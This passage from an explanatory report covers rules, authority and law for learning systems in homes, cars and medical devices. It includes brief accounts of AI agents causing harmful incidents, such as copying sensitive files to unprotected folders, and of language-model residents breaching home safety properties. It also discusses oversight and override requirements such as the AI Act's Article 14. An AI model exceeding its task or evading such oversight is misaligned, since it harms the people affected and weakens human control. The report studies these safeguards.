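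Courts and insurers might welcome such a clear test, because they could often apply it using just a car's records of speed and distance. But the test gives only a yes or no for each car, whereas the Florida jury could assign Tesla a third of the fault. Mobileye also has an interest in a standard under which a car that follows the formula is never to blame.

Even under this model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for a crash. For example, a car is following another at a safe distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a third car that has stopped in the lane. The follower, which could not see the stopped car, runs into it. The follower is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping its own safe distance. The leading car broke the rules but did not take part in the crash. Requiring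 every car to allow for a hidden obstacle would solve this, but by the paper's figures a car at 30 metres a second that brakes at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres behind the next one, and drivers on motorways often keep much less.

### Testing a home against stated properties

Once people have listed what must always or never be true of a home, software can also test the home against that list before anything goes wrong. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) did this with ten safety properties for a simulated room, including that the heater and the air conditioner must never run together and that the window must be closed while everyone is away. They wrote each property in a formal logic that covers time, so a program could check it every simulated minute. The room had seven devices, including a heater, a vent and a window, and the simulation used weather recorded at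 a station in Natick, Massachusetts, between 2018 and 2023.

When the room ran on its rules alone, it breached only four of the ten properties, and rarely. When language models played the resident and chose new device settings every half-hour, it breached all ten more often. The most common breaches were temperatures and humidity outside the permitted range and windows left open while everyone was away. Rules that look safe in a test without people may therefore be unsafe in a home where people change the settings.

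The simulation does not show how often real residents would cause breaches. The three language models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, and the instructions may have confused them. The number 1 meant "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window, which could explain some of the open windows. The researchers' sample answer gave the temperature as 0 °C and, two lines later, as 16 °C. The simulation also covered only one room.

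It is easy to make a mistake when translating a limit into logic. In two of the ten listed properties, the formula doesn't match the words. For example, the words require the heater to be off when the room is too warm and nobody is home, but the formula requires it to be off when either is true. In January, that would leave an empty house unheated, with a risk of burst pipes. If a resident had also set a minimum of 16 °C, no action would satisfy both limits on a cold day with nobody home. A checker would enforce the formula as written, so somebody has to compare it with the words.

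Properties like these can cover only hazards that someone thought of. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) argue in *AIR* that preventive checks for AI agents will always be incomplete, and propose learning from each incident. After each step an agent takes, their system checks whether something harmful has happened, such as a sensitive file being copied to an unprotected folder. If so, it undoes the damage, stops the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests with three types of agent, the system detected more than 90 per cent of incidents, and the new rules prevented more than 95 per cent from recurring.

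However, the agent checks only for incidents that someone has described in advance. The new rules are also sentences that a language model interprets, so they are not strictly fixed limits, and a model that misjudges a plan may misjudge the rule as well. It would be safer to have the method draft a limit after each incident and have a person turn the draft into a simple check. In a home, waiting for an incident is acceptable when the risk is a wasted afternoon of heating, but much less so when it involves the front door.

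### What a bound leaves out

A system can stay within every limit and still treat people badly. Suppose one resident likes the living room at 19 °C and another at 21 °C, and the family allows anything from 18 to 22 °C. If the first resident turns the dial more often, the controller may learn mostly from them and settle on 19 °C for good, leaving the second resident cold all winter.

Driving has the same problem. A car that always keeps its distance of 40.4 metres may still never let anyone merge. A limit on distance would not have stopped the Waymo car that tried to get around the highway patrol, since it hit nobody. Engineers could add a limit for police cars parked across a lane, but they could not list every situation that calls for consideration for other people.

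Some of these goods can be seen only over time. Mozer's lighting system tested dimmer settings one evening at a time, and no single evening would have broken a sensible limit on brightness. A family could instead limit the pattern, for example by requiring that the temperature follow the same person's preference in no more than two out of three disagreements. The family would first have to decide which disagreements count, whether a child's preference counts as much as an adult's, and whether two out of three is fair.

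## Who may decide, override and object

A family that wants the temperature to match the same person's preference in no more than two out of three disagreements has to decide whose preferences count. These might include the preferences of a guest, or of the energy company that wants the house to use less power at six in the evening. Rules about authority determine who sets a system's goals, who may override it, whose override wins, and what people can do about a system they never agreed to.

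### One cold evening

At six o'clock on a January evening, it is 0 °C outside the example home and 21 °C inside. Anna likes it at 21 °C, but Ben would prefer 19 °C because he pays the bill. His mother, who is staying for the week, feels the cold more than either of them and has no account in the heating app. Ben has signed a contract that lets the energy company pause the heat pump when demand for electricity is high, and the company now pauses it for an hour.

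Without heating, the house cools by about two degrees in that hour, to about 19 °C by seven. The pause has settled the argument in Ben's favour, although the company didn't know that he and Anna disagreed, and Anna never signed the contract.

Anna turns up the dial. If the latest command takes priority, as on an ordinary thermostat, the heat pump starts, and Ben can turn the heating down again from his phone. This rule is simple, but it favours whoever is more persistent or has the app to hand. It also leaves out Ben's mother, who would like 22 °C but doesn't feel entitled to touch the dial.

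### Rules that nobody can learn by watching

Hoffner and Kaufman (2024) argue in *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* that residents are only one source of a home's rules. A council may limit noise at certain hours, an energy supplier may want appliances to run at certain times, and a homeowner may insist that the house never falls below 5 °C, so that the pipes don't freeze. Software cannot learn these rules by observing the residents, because the rules protect other people's interests. If a household plays loud music every Saturday night, its records are good evidence that it likes doing so, but they contain nothing about the neighbours. Another year of records would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that the music is acceptable.

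In this design, anyone with permission can propose a rule to a Rule Administrator, who may be a person or a program that applies a written policy. The administrator checks that the proposer is allowed to see and change the things the rule affects, and that the rule doesn't conflict with an existing one. The learning software proposes rules through the same process. If a resident rejects its suggestion, it needs stronger evidence before it can suggest the same rule again.

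When two people's rules conflict, the system settles it by ranking users in a tree. The administrator is at the top, and anyone who adds a user ranks above that user. The higher-ranked person's rule always applies. If the two have the same rank, the closest person above both decides. In the example home, if Ben set up the system and added Anna, the house stays at 19 °C. Software can apply this method instantly, but it gives Ben authority over the heating just because he set up the system.

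A more useful part of the design is a table that divides authority by subject. In Hoffner and Kaufman's example, the homeowner may set any temperature but may not see or change the lights, while the resident may set any temperature above 5 °C. A table like this could keep a landlord's pipes from freezing without letting the landlord choose a tenant's living-room temperature, provided that somebody limits the landlord's entry in the table to a minimum temperature.

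The electricity company and the council can start with permission only to make recommendations, and the administrator can give them more authority. This works for a tip about running the washing machine at two in the morning, but less well for a noise limit, which binds the household whether or not its administrator accepts it. Hoffner and Kaufman's prototype, with an air conditioner, a washing machine, a smart plug and an irrigation system, showed that the software could work, but not whether a family would accept a hierarchy.

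### Settling a dispute between equals

A family that rejects ranks might average the two preferred temperatures, 19 and 21 °C, to get 20 °C. But averaging rewards exaggeration. If Ben enters 17, the average falls to the 19 he wanted. Anna can then enter 25 to bring it back up to the 21 she wanted.

With three people, the software could use the middle value instead. If Ben wants 19, Anna 21 and Ben's mother 22, the house goes to 21 °C, and Ben can't lower it by entering 15. But Ben pays for the heating and wouldn't get the temperature he wants on any evening of the visit. A turn-taking rule would let him choose on some evenings, but his mother would be cold on those evenings.

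None of these methods can determine whether the person who pays the bill or the person who feels the cold has the stronger claim, so the household has to work that out. The software can at least be designed not to settle the question by accident, for instance by making each override expire after two hours so that one evening's change doesn't become next month's schedule.

### Great Britain's rules for car chargers

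Governments have also written such rules. Since 30 June 2022, most new chargers sold for private use at homes and workplaces in Great Britain have had to comply with *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*. Whether a charger's behaviour is learned or programmed, the regulations specify what it must do by default and what its owner must be able to change.

Suppose Anna plugs in the car at 5:30 pm on a Thursday. The charger must come with default charging hours outside peak hours, which are 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays. It must also let its owner accept, change or remove those defaults when first using it. Ben, the owner, accepted the default of 10 pm to 6 am, so the car will start charging at 10 pm.

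At ten the charger waits again, for a random time of up to ten minutes. Without this delay, the default hours could make many chargers start at once. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each started at exactly ten, demand would jump instantly by 700 MW. With the starts spread evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by 70 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. Each charger must also be able to wait up to 30 minutes, and someone must be able to change the maximum remotely.

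If Anna needs to leave for the airport at eight, she can't wait until ten to charge her car. The regulations therefore require that the owner can override the default hours, cancel the random delay, and override any demand response, which is when a company changes the charging to suit the grid. Charging for two and a half hours at 7 kW would give Anna 17.5 kWh, enough to drive roughly 100 km. The charger must refuse an override only if the override could endanger somebody.

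But the right belongs to the owner, Ben. The regulations mention other users, for example to prevent them from making a dangerous override, but don't require a charger to let them override anything.

How much the right matters also depends on how many people use it. The *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024), carried out for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, drew on interviews with owners in the first year or so of the rules. It found that households were more likely to ignore the smart features than to override them. The samples were small, and owners may have learned more since. But if most people leave the settings alone, whoever chose the default hours in practice decides when most cars charge.

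In December 2025 the UK government issued a draft replacement for consultation, the *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*. It would extend the right to override to heat pumps and home batteries from 31 December 2027, and give it to the "end-user" instead of the owner. Anna would probably count as an end-user. Some overrides would expire, so a charger whose user cancels the random delay would apply the delay again next time. Appliances would have to reject any company signal or user command that put people or property at risk.

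The draft doesn't settle what happens when two end-users disagree. At a workplace, "end-user" includes the person who controls the charger, so an employer and an employee could both have the right to override and want opposite things. BEAMA (2026), a trade association for manufacturers, objected for other reasons, saying that the regulations could not be implemented in their current form.

### What the energy company may do

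Ben's contract also raises the question of what counts as permission. The charger maker myenergi tells customers in *Smart charge point regulations explained* that, in accordance with the 2021 regulations, "your device will be enrolled" in demand response run by a partner company. But the regulations require only that a charger is capable of demand response and that its owner can override it, not that anyone takes part.

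Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026), from Great Britain's energy regulator, is stricter about this. Companies that control customers' appliances must get explicit permission, not assume that customers are willing, and explain how far their control extends. Firms will need a licence to do this from March 2028, according to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026).

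The guidance is weaker on overrides. It lists offering one among the things firms "should" do, which are only strongly encouraged, rather than those they "must" do. Ben can always override his charger, because the 2021 regulations require the product itself to allow it. He has no such guarantee for his heat pump until the draft regulations apply, even though an hour without heating in January could do more harm than an hour without charging.

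Ofgem also warns that these services may not suit people with certain health conditions, and requires firms to help customers update their preferences if their health or household needs change. A visit from Ben's mother changes his household's needs, but Ben is the customer, so her comfort depends on whether he notices that she is cold and contacts the company.

### People who never agreed

A guest cannot reasonably be expected to read a heating contract. It would be enough to give the spare room its own dial, with a range set by the hosts, and to end her changes when she leaves. The software should not learn from her changes, or it could repeat the error of the Nest thermostat that mistook a visiting daughter's preference for a routine.

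Systems designed without guests in mind can treat them as a threat. One of Hoffner and Kaufman's sample rules warns a resident called Joe if anyone is in the house while all the tenants are out. In the example home, it would report Ben's mother as a possible intruder whenever she was there alone. Their rule language has roles for people such as cleaners, so a guest role would solve this if someone remembered to add her.

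On a public street, almost everyone is in the guest's position. Steenkamp and de Kreek, in a chapter of Acharya and colleagues' collection, discuss cars that scan number plates in Dutch cities to find vehicles parked without payment. They describe a woman who stopped in an electric rental car to carry holiday bags up to a fourth-floor flat. She didn't pay, because loading and unloading is free, and she was fined. The city rejected her appeal because unloading had to be immediate and the inspection had not shown any unloading.

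In the dispute, the city seemed to take "immediate" to mean staying within sight of the car, while she took it to mean unloading as fast as the stairs allowed. An attendant on foot might have met her on the way down, but a scan car passes in seconds, and the official who later looks at the photographs cannot see the stairs.

Steenkamp and de Kreek held workshops to redesign the process. In one proposal, the car's owner gets a message as soon as the scan car passes, and can explain before anyone issues a fine. In another, the driver leaves a note such as "I am unloading" under the windscreen wiper, and the scan car reads it and returns about ten minutes later. If the parked car has gone, there is no fine.

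The message would probably not have helped the woman in the example, because a rental company owned her car. The note would have worked for her, and for people without a smartphone. Some drivers would leave a note every time, but with the second visit they could gain only about ten minutes of free parking. The workshops produced these ideas without testing them, so nobody knows how many unfair fines either proposal would prevent or what the second visits would cost.

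Officials told the researchers they worried about losing human scale in decisions, yet municipalities often resist giving staff more discretion because people might exploit it. Discretion can also be unfair, since a sympathetic attendant may forgive one driver and fine another. Steenkamp and de Kreek say little about this, but their proposals mostly avoid the problem because they add information before the decision without leaving the result to someone's mood.

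### Contestable AI

The woman could object to the fine but not override it. An override changes what a system does now, while a person who objects asks somebody responsible to justify a decision and perhaps change the rule behind it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) calls a system contestable if it is open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design.

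They drew five features of such systems from earlier research: safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to influence automated decisions, explanations, a way to request review by a person, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. For parking, these could be a second check before any fine, a chance for the driver to report unloading, access to the photographs and the rule applied, an official with power to cancel the fine, and records that a newspaper or council committee could search for patterns. They also list practices for the organisation, such as involving people with opposing views in development and monitoring the system after launch.

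The framework synthesizes other people's work, so it doesn't prove that contestable systems make better decisions. An appeals process can also leave most errors in place. If a city issues 1,000 wrong fines, one driver in ten objects, and four-fifths of the objections succeed, the city cancels 80 fines and keeps the money from 920. The drivers who object will tend to be those with the time and confidence to do it. An appeals process does much more good if the city responds to a successful objection by looking for similar cases, which is a reason to treat objections as evidence about the rule.

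The Incredible Machine, a Dutch design studio, designed a transparent charging station, a public charger with a display that shows drivers how the software is sharing limited power between cars. Suppose a station has 22 kW for three cars that could each take 11 kW. An equal split would give each about 7.3 kW. If one driver has to leave in an hour and the others are staying overnight, the software might instead give that car 11 kW and the others 5.5 kW each. The display lets a driver getting 5.5 kW see that another car has priority, when they might otherwise think the charger was faulty.

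Alfrink and colleagues built and evaluated a prototype of a similar charge point for *Tensions in transparent urban AI* (2023). The experts they spoke to hoped that transparency would make people accept the system. Citizens were mostly indifferent to the AI, found the extra information a burden, and questioned its point when they had no control. A driver who sees that the split is unfair but can't enter a departure time or complain to anyone can't act on that information and may be annoyed by it. The display is more useful to the council that sets the priorities, or to a group of drivers who want to change them.

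### When fewer controls work better

The iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, is a good test of whether more override is always better. Their bodies make little or no insulin, so they need doses all day. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over the years, and too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar within an hour.

With many automated insulin pumps, the user and doctor must still set the background doses and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, and the user can order extra insulin. The iLet starts from the user's body weight and calculates the doses itself using a glucose sensor. Users tell it whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller. They can choose a slightly higher or lower glucose target, but they cannot order a correction dose.

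*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) compared 219 people using the iLet with 107 who continued their usual care with a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. After 13 weeks it had fallen from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7 per cent in the usual-care group. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points, a worthwhile improvement, and the iLet group spent no more time at very low glucose levels than the usual-care group.

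Severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual care. Over 13 weeks, that is roughly ten events with the iLet and three with usual care, too few to show a difference or rule one out.

Later results also show better blood sugar control. When 90 people from the usual-care group switched to the iLet for 13 weeks, their average HbA1c fell from 7.7 to 7.1 per cent. US regulators cleared the pump in 2023, and its maker, Beta Bionics, has since reported improvements among its customers. Neither result has a comparison group, so they can't establish whether the pump affects the risk of severe lows.

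The trial is strong evidence against the claim that people always do better with more control over each dose. It doesn't show that removing controls caused the gain, because the iLet group also got a new automated pump, while many people in the other group had no automation. Time in the healthy glucose range rose by 11 percentage points compared with the control group in both the iLet trial and a 2019 trial of Control-IQ, which leaves users many more settings. The participants differed, so the trials don't show which system is better, but they suggest that automation may matter more than the number of controls.

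Users of the iLet also keep important authority. They choose whether to wear it, can adjust its goal a little, and can take it off and go back to injections, but they give up control over how it reaches that goal. This is easier to accept for a pump than for a house, because a pump has one user and a target on which patients and doctors largely agree, and a sensor shows within minutes whether it is working. Anna and Ben disagree about the target itself, so a heating controller with no dial would enforce whichever temperature the company or the account holder had chosen. They could still leave the hourly running of the heat pump to software without losing anything they care about.

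Having fewer controls is also a bigger drawback for some people than for others. In the trial, people who started with higher blood sugar benefited most from the pump. Someone who already doses well by hand has less to gain from it and may miss the correction button more, which is a good reason to offer several kinds of pump.

### Promises from designers

Designers have tried to set their own rules without waiting for regulators. In *Calling for a Revolution*, Fritsch, Shklovski and Douglas-Jones (2018) analysed 28 European documents from 2010 to 2017 that called for responsible technology, mostly connected products. Only seven called themselves manifestos. The others included guidelines, essays, a piece of software and an earlier report from ThingsCon, the network that published Acharya and colleagues' collection.

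Many of the documents contain objections to technology that people cannot see or understand. Some list specific demands, such as updates for a reasonable period, products that people can repair, or an off button. Arduino, which makes electronics kits, wanted users to control who has access to their data. Other documents give designers advice so general that almost any company could agree to it without changing a product, such as being sceptical of hype or thinking about people before technology.

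Fritsch and colleagues found little agreement on who should take responsibility, or for what. Most manifesto authors placed it in the daily work of designers and developers, and none explicitly called for political or legal change. Fritsch and colleagues criticise this as "responsibilisation", making individuals answerable for problems they have limited power to solve. For example, a designer could use a manifesto to argue that a lock should not open for a stolen phone, but it would not give the designer the power to overrule a manager who wants the lock in the shops by Christmas.

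Responsibility can then shift to the customer. If a designer's duty is to make a product understandable, a company may feel it has done its part once it has published a clear explanation, and that anyone still unhappy should have chosen another product. But Anna didn't choose the heat pump contract, and Ben's mother didn't choose anything. The design studio Topp resists this view in one of the documents, arguing that companies should not simply hand control of data over to users.

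Alfrink, writing in Acharya and colleagues, argues that individual good intentions are not enough to counter large companies, so designers should join unions and professional associations, and build products that communities can inspect, reprogram or switch off together. Alfrink admits that such products would probably have fewer resources than corporate ones, and that it is an open question whether the approach can shift control.

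Unlike manifestos, Britain's charger rules were compulsory. Manufacturers complained about the short deadline and the cost, and some temporarily sold chargers that did not comply. But by early 2023, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's evaluation, manufacturers reported that more than 90 per cent of charger models on the market had the required features, apart from the security ones. Designers can write a manifesto before lawmakers understand a product, and a specific demand in it, such as an off button, could later become law. A general pledge to be responsible is harder to enforce because nobody can inspect a charger to see whether it has been kept.

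## What the law requires of products that learn

Rules are harder to write for a product whose behaviour changes after the sale than for one with fixed features. An inspector can check whether a British car charger has an override, because the regulations name that feature. No single law covers products that learn. In the EU, the AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee some learned systems, the Machinery Regulation limits how far a machine may change itself, and a directive on defective products determines who pays for harm. These laws have different scopes and start on different dates, so one may apply to a product when the others do not.

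### Oversight by design

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppose a lift has a camera and a learned model that checks whether anyone is standing in the doorway before the doors close. The company that makes this system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in a way that suits the risk, the setting and the system's independence. The company can build the means of oversight into the lift, specify steps for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or do both. The people whom the deployer puts in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

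1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults. A caretaker would need to know, for example, that the camera misses people in poor light.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
3. Interpret the output correctly. If a screen shows that the doorway is "71 per cent clear", the caretaker must be able to tell whether that means a small dog or an uncertain model.
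4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a lift, that should not mean stopping between floors with people inside.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

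An inspector can test the last two items by pressing the button. The first three depend partly on the caretaker, and the evidence on oversight gives little reason to think that knowing about automation bias prevents it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. A company could provide everything on the list, and the caretaker might still correct only a third of the model's mistakes.

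Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A landlord who deployed a high-risk heating system could not leave its oversight to a tenant who wasn't allowed to adjust the thermostat. But someone who uses a system for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. A person who wears an insulin pump at home is its only overseer for most of the day, and these requirements seem to be written for employees.

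### Which parts of the house are covered

These duties have not started yet for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. A company that lawfully sells one unit before then may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation does not settle whether retraining counts as such a change. If retraining doesn't count, a company could launch a product in July 2028, retrain it every month and keep selling it without ever meeting the requirements.

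The amendment also narrowed which AI systems in products count as high-risk. An AI system built into a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A safety component is now a part that is meant to protect people's health and safety or their property, or whose failure endangers them. The company decides what the part is meant to do.

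Three new paragraphs refine this definition, as shown in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text from a non-profit that works on AI risk. The first excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of functions such as performance, automation or convenience. The second still covers any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Under the third, outside assessments that concern only other risks, such as radio interference, do not count.

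The door lock that learns when to open is probably not high-risk, although it could do more harm than most other things in the house. The company can call this feature a convenience. The family can reply that a lock that opens for a thief endangers the people inside, and they probably have the better argument, but it doesn't help them. Under the EU's rules for radio equipment, which cover products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, a company may assess physical and electrical safety itself. It needs an outside body only for matters such as the use of radio frequencies, and only if it hasn't followed the official standards. Under the last of the new paragraphs, outside assessments of those matters don't count.

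The heating controller's purpose is comfort and efficiency, so it is normally not a safety component. But it could become one because a fault that left a frail guest in an unheated house in January would endanger health. If a plain thermostat outside the learned part keeps the house above 16 °C, a failure of the learned part no longer creates this danger. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to use fixed limits.

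| Product | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | Probably not | Comfort and efficiency, if a fixed limit prevents dangerous cold |
| Blinds | Probably not | Convenience |
| Door lock | Probably not | No outside assessment of health and safety |
| Car charger | Probably not | Convenience, and no outside assessment of health and safety |
| Driving software in the car | Yes, but Article 14 does not apply directly | Vehicle laws are to adopt equivalent requirements |
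| Insulin pump that learns | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | A fault endangers the wearer, and an outside body assesses the pump |

The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, and the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027. A lock that identified passers-by without their involvement might fall under the entry on remote identification. Software that keeps the electricity grid safe by controlling thousands of chargers might fall under the entry on critical infrastructure.

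The narrower definition makes sense for the blinds, since a blind that closes at the wrong time does little harm and a small company could hardly afford a long approval process for it. But companies apply the definition to one product at a time. One company's heater may be harmless until somebody installs another company's automatic window, which opens when the heater warms the room. Neither product is likely to count as high-risk, and nobody has to assess the pair.

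### Machines that go on learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, deals more directly with products that keep learning. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The regulation excludes most household appliances for domestic use but covers electrically operated furniture, so a motorised bed counts as machinery, while a robot vacuum and probably the heat pump do not.

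The regulation generally covers garden machines. Suppose the family buys a robot lawnmower with a camera and a learned model that stops the blades when a child comes near. An annex sets specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The mower must not act beyond its defined task and area of movement, so it may learn a better route across the lawn but must not learn to mow the neighbour's lawn. It must record data about its safety decisions, and the company must keep that data for a year. People must also be able to correct the mower at all times so that it stays safe.

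The annex also limits the learning itself. The company's risk assessment must set bounds for the safety functions, and neither the mower nor its owner may change settings beyond those bounds in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The company must log each version of the safety software it uploads and keep that record for five years after the upload. The log should help engineers explain a past decision, although it may miss what the mower learned between uploads.

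"Correct" is vague here. It could mean retraining the model, which may take months, or just switching the mower off. The regulation's 38 definitions also do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that the company trained before the sale and then froze. The answer affects costs, because a European Parliament summary lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour among six categories that require outside assessment.

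Until July 2026, a mower like this was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements. The amendment moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex for products that follow their own sector's rules, which already included cars. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety standards body KAN, describes the move as a late change that long remained contentious. The move should save companies from assessing the same machine twice, but nobody can judge how well it protects people until the Commission has written the requirements.

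### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with learning differently, by approving particular changes in advance. A company normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that the company wants to retrain often. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application.

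The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts. Suppose the maker of an insulin pump like the iLet wants to retrain the model that calculates doses for meals.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, its expected effect, whether the software updates itself or people make the change, and whether every pump gets the same version. "Retrain the meal model on newer data from the same sensors, for all users" would be a suitable entry, but "improve dosing" would be too vague.

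The modification protocol explains how the company will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and the release, including what the company will tell users. If a new version misses a pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, a retrained model might do better on average but worse for people who eat very little.

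The pass mark is the hardest part to set, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose users of the current version have ten severe lows per 100 person-years, and the company tests each new version on 200 people for 13 weeks. That is 50 person-years, so the company should expect five severe lows. To allow for chance, it might reject a version only if there are ten or more. It would then wrongly reject an equally safe version about 3 per cent of the time, but it would pass a version that caused a third more severe lows about 86 per cent of the time. The plan would also need a more sensitive measure, such as the time users spend at very low glucose levels.

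The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change that the company determined in advance and documented for the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. The Machinery Regulation also defines a substantial modification as one "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". The American plan is stricter in one respect, because a public authority always examines it. Under all three laws, a company that plans changes in advance has less work later, but it also has a reason to describe its plans as broadly as the assessor will accept.

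### Who pays

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Its first version applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

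Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. This makes the responsibility gap much less of a problem in practice, since a company can owe compensation even if nobody there deserves blame.

Software counts as a product. An online service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, as with the heating service in the example home. The heat pump's manufacturer is liable for a defect in that service if it supplied the service or agreed to the connection.

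A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" and the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it, which here include the heater and the window. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so, which is probably the family's strongest point against the lock.

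Under the old rules, a company could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, which would include a fault that a product learned in a customer's home. The new directive keeps this defence but removes it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it is able to supply updates, so the maker of a connected lock cannot defend itself by showing that the lock learned the fault after it was sold. The maker also cannot easily leave automatic unlocking on for months while it retrains the model, because it would be failing to supply an update needed for safety.

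Another defence resembles Matthias's argument about machines whose errors nobody could have predicted. A company is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. It is not enough that the company didn't know about the defect or couldn't predict one particular mistake. Any lock maker can find out that people steal phones, and researchers have published a checker that finds chains like the one linking the heater and the window.

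If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. The thief's part in the burglary does not reduce what a company owes, but the family's own fault can. A company could argue that a resident who ignored the message "Front door unlocked" was careless, and the resident might then bear some of the cost.

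### Proving a learned fault

A family cannot examine a model on a company's servers. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

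- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption is better suited to products that learn. It applies if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. It can also cover the link between the defect and the damage. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

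The lock did not obviously malfunction, since it had learned to open for the phone and did so. The family would therefore probably need the presumption about complexity, which depends on "excessive difficulties", a term the directive does not define. They would also depend on the company's records. Disclosure covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never saved the version running that afternoon has nothing to hand over. The lock is probably not high-risk, in which case the AI Act's duty to keep logs does not apply either. A judge might treat the missing records as part of the difficulty, but a company that kept poor records could still end up better off than one that kept good records.

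The family with the lawnmower has three years to start a claim from the time they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires the company to keep the mower's safety records for only one year, and only so that it can show an authority that the machine complies. If the parents wait 18 months after an accident, the company may have lawfully deleted the most useful evidence.

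### Which countries have passed their laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, only Hungary had passed one as of June. Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden had published drafts. Some of these drafts have probably become law since then, but countries without a draft in June had little time left to meet the deadline.

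A delay in changing national law matters to families because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until the law changes, a court has to apply the existing rules and interpret them in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

The drafts also differ on important points, even though the directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient. The directive makes an exception for the defence based on scientific knowledge, which Finland's draft leaves out and the German and Swedish drafts keep. Sweden's draft treats the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of proof, which other countries may not accept. Until the EU's Court of Justice settles the directive's meaning, the family's chances against the same lock company could depend on where they live.

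### What Britain may do

The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products. The Act covers "any goods or electricity", as quoted in Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026). A lock containing software counts as goods, but a heating app the family downloads may not. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) therefore includes the question of whether the definition should cover software. On 8 October 2026 the Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on its provisional answers.

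The main proposals on the Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*, would extend strict liability to software and AI systems, however a company supplies them, and keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), a company that fails to supply software updates could no longer argue that the defect arose after the sale, much as in the EU.

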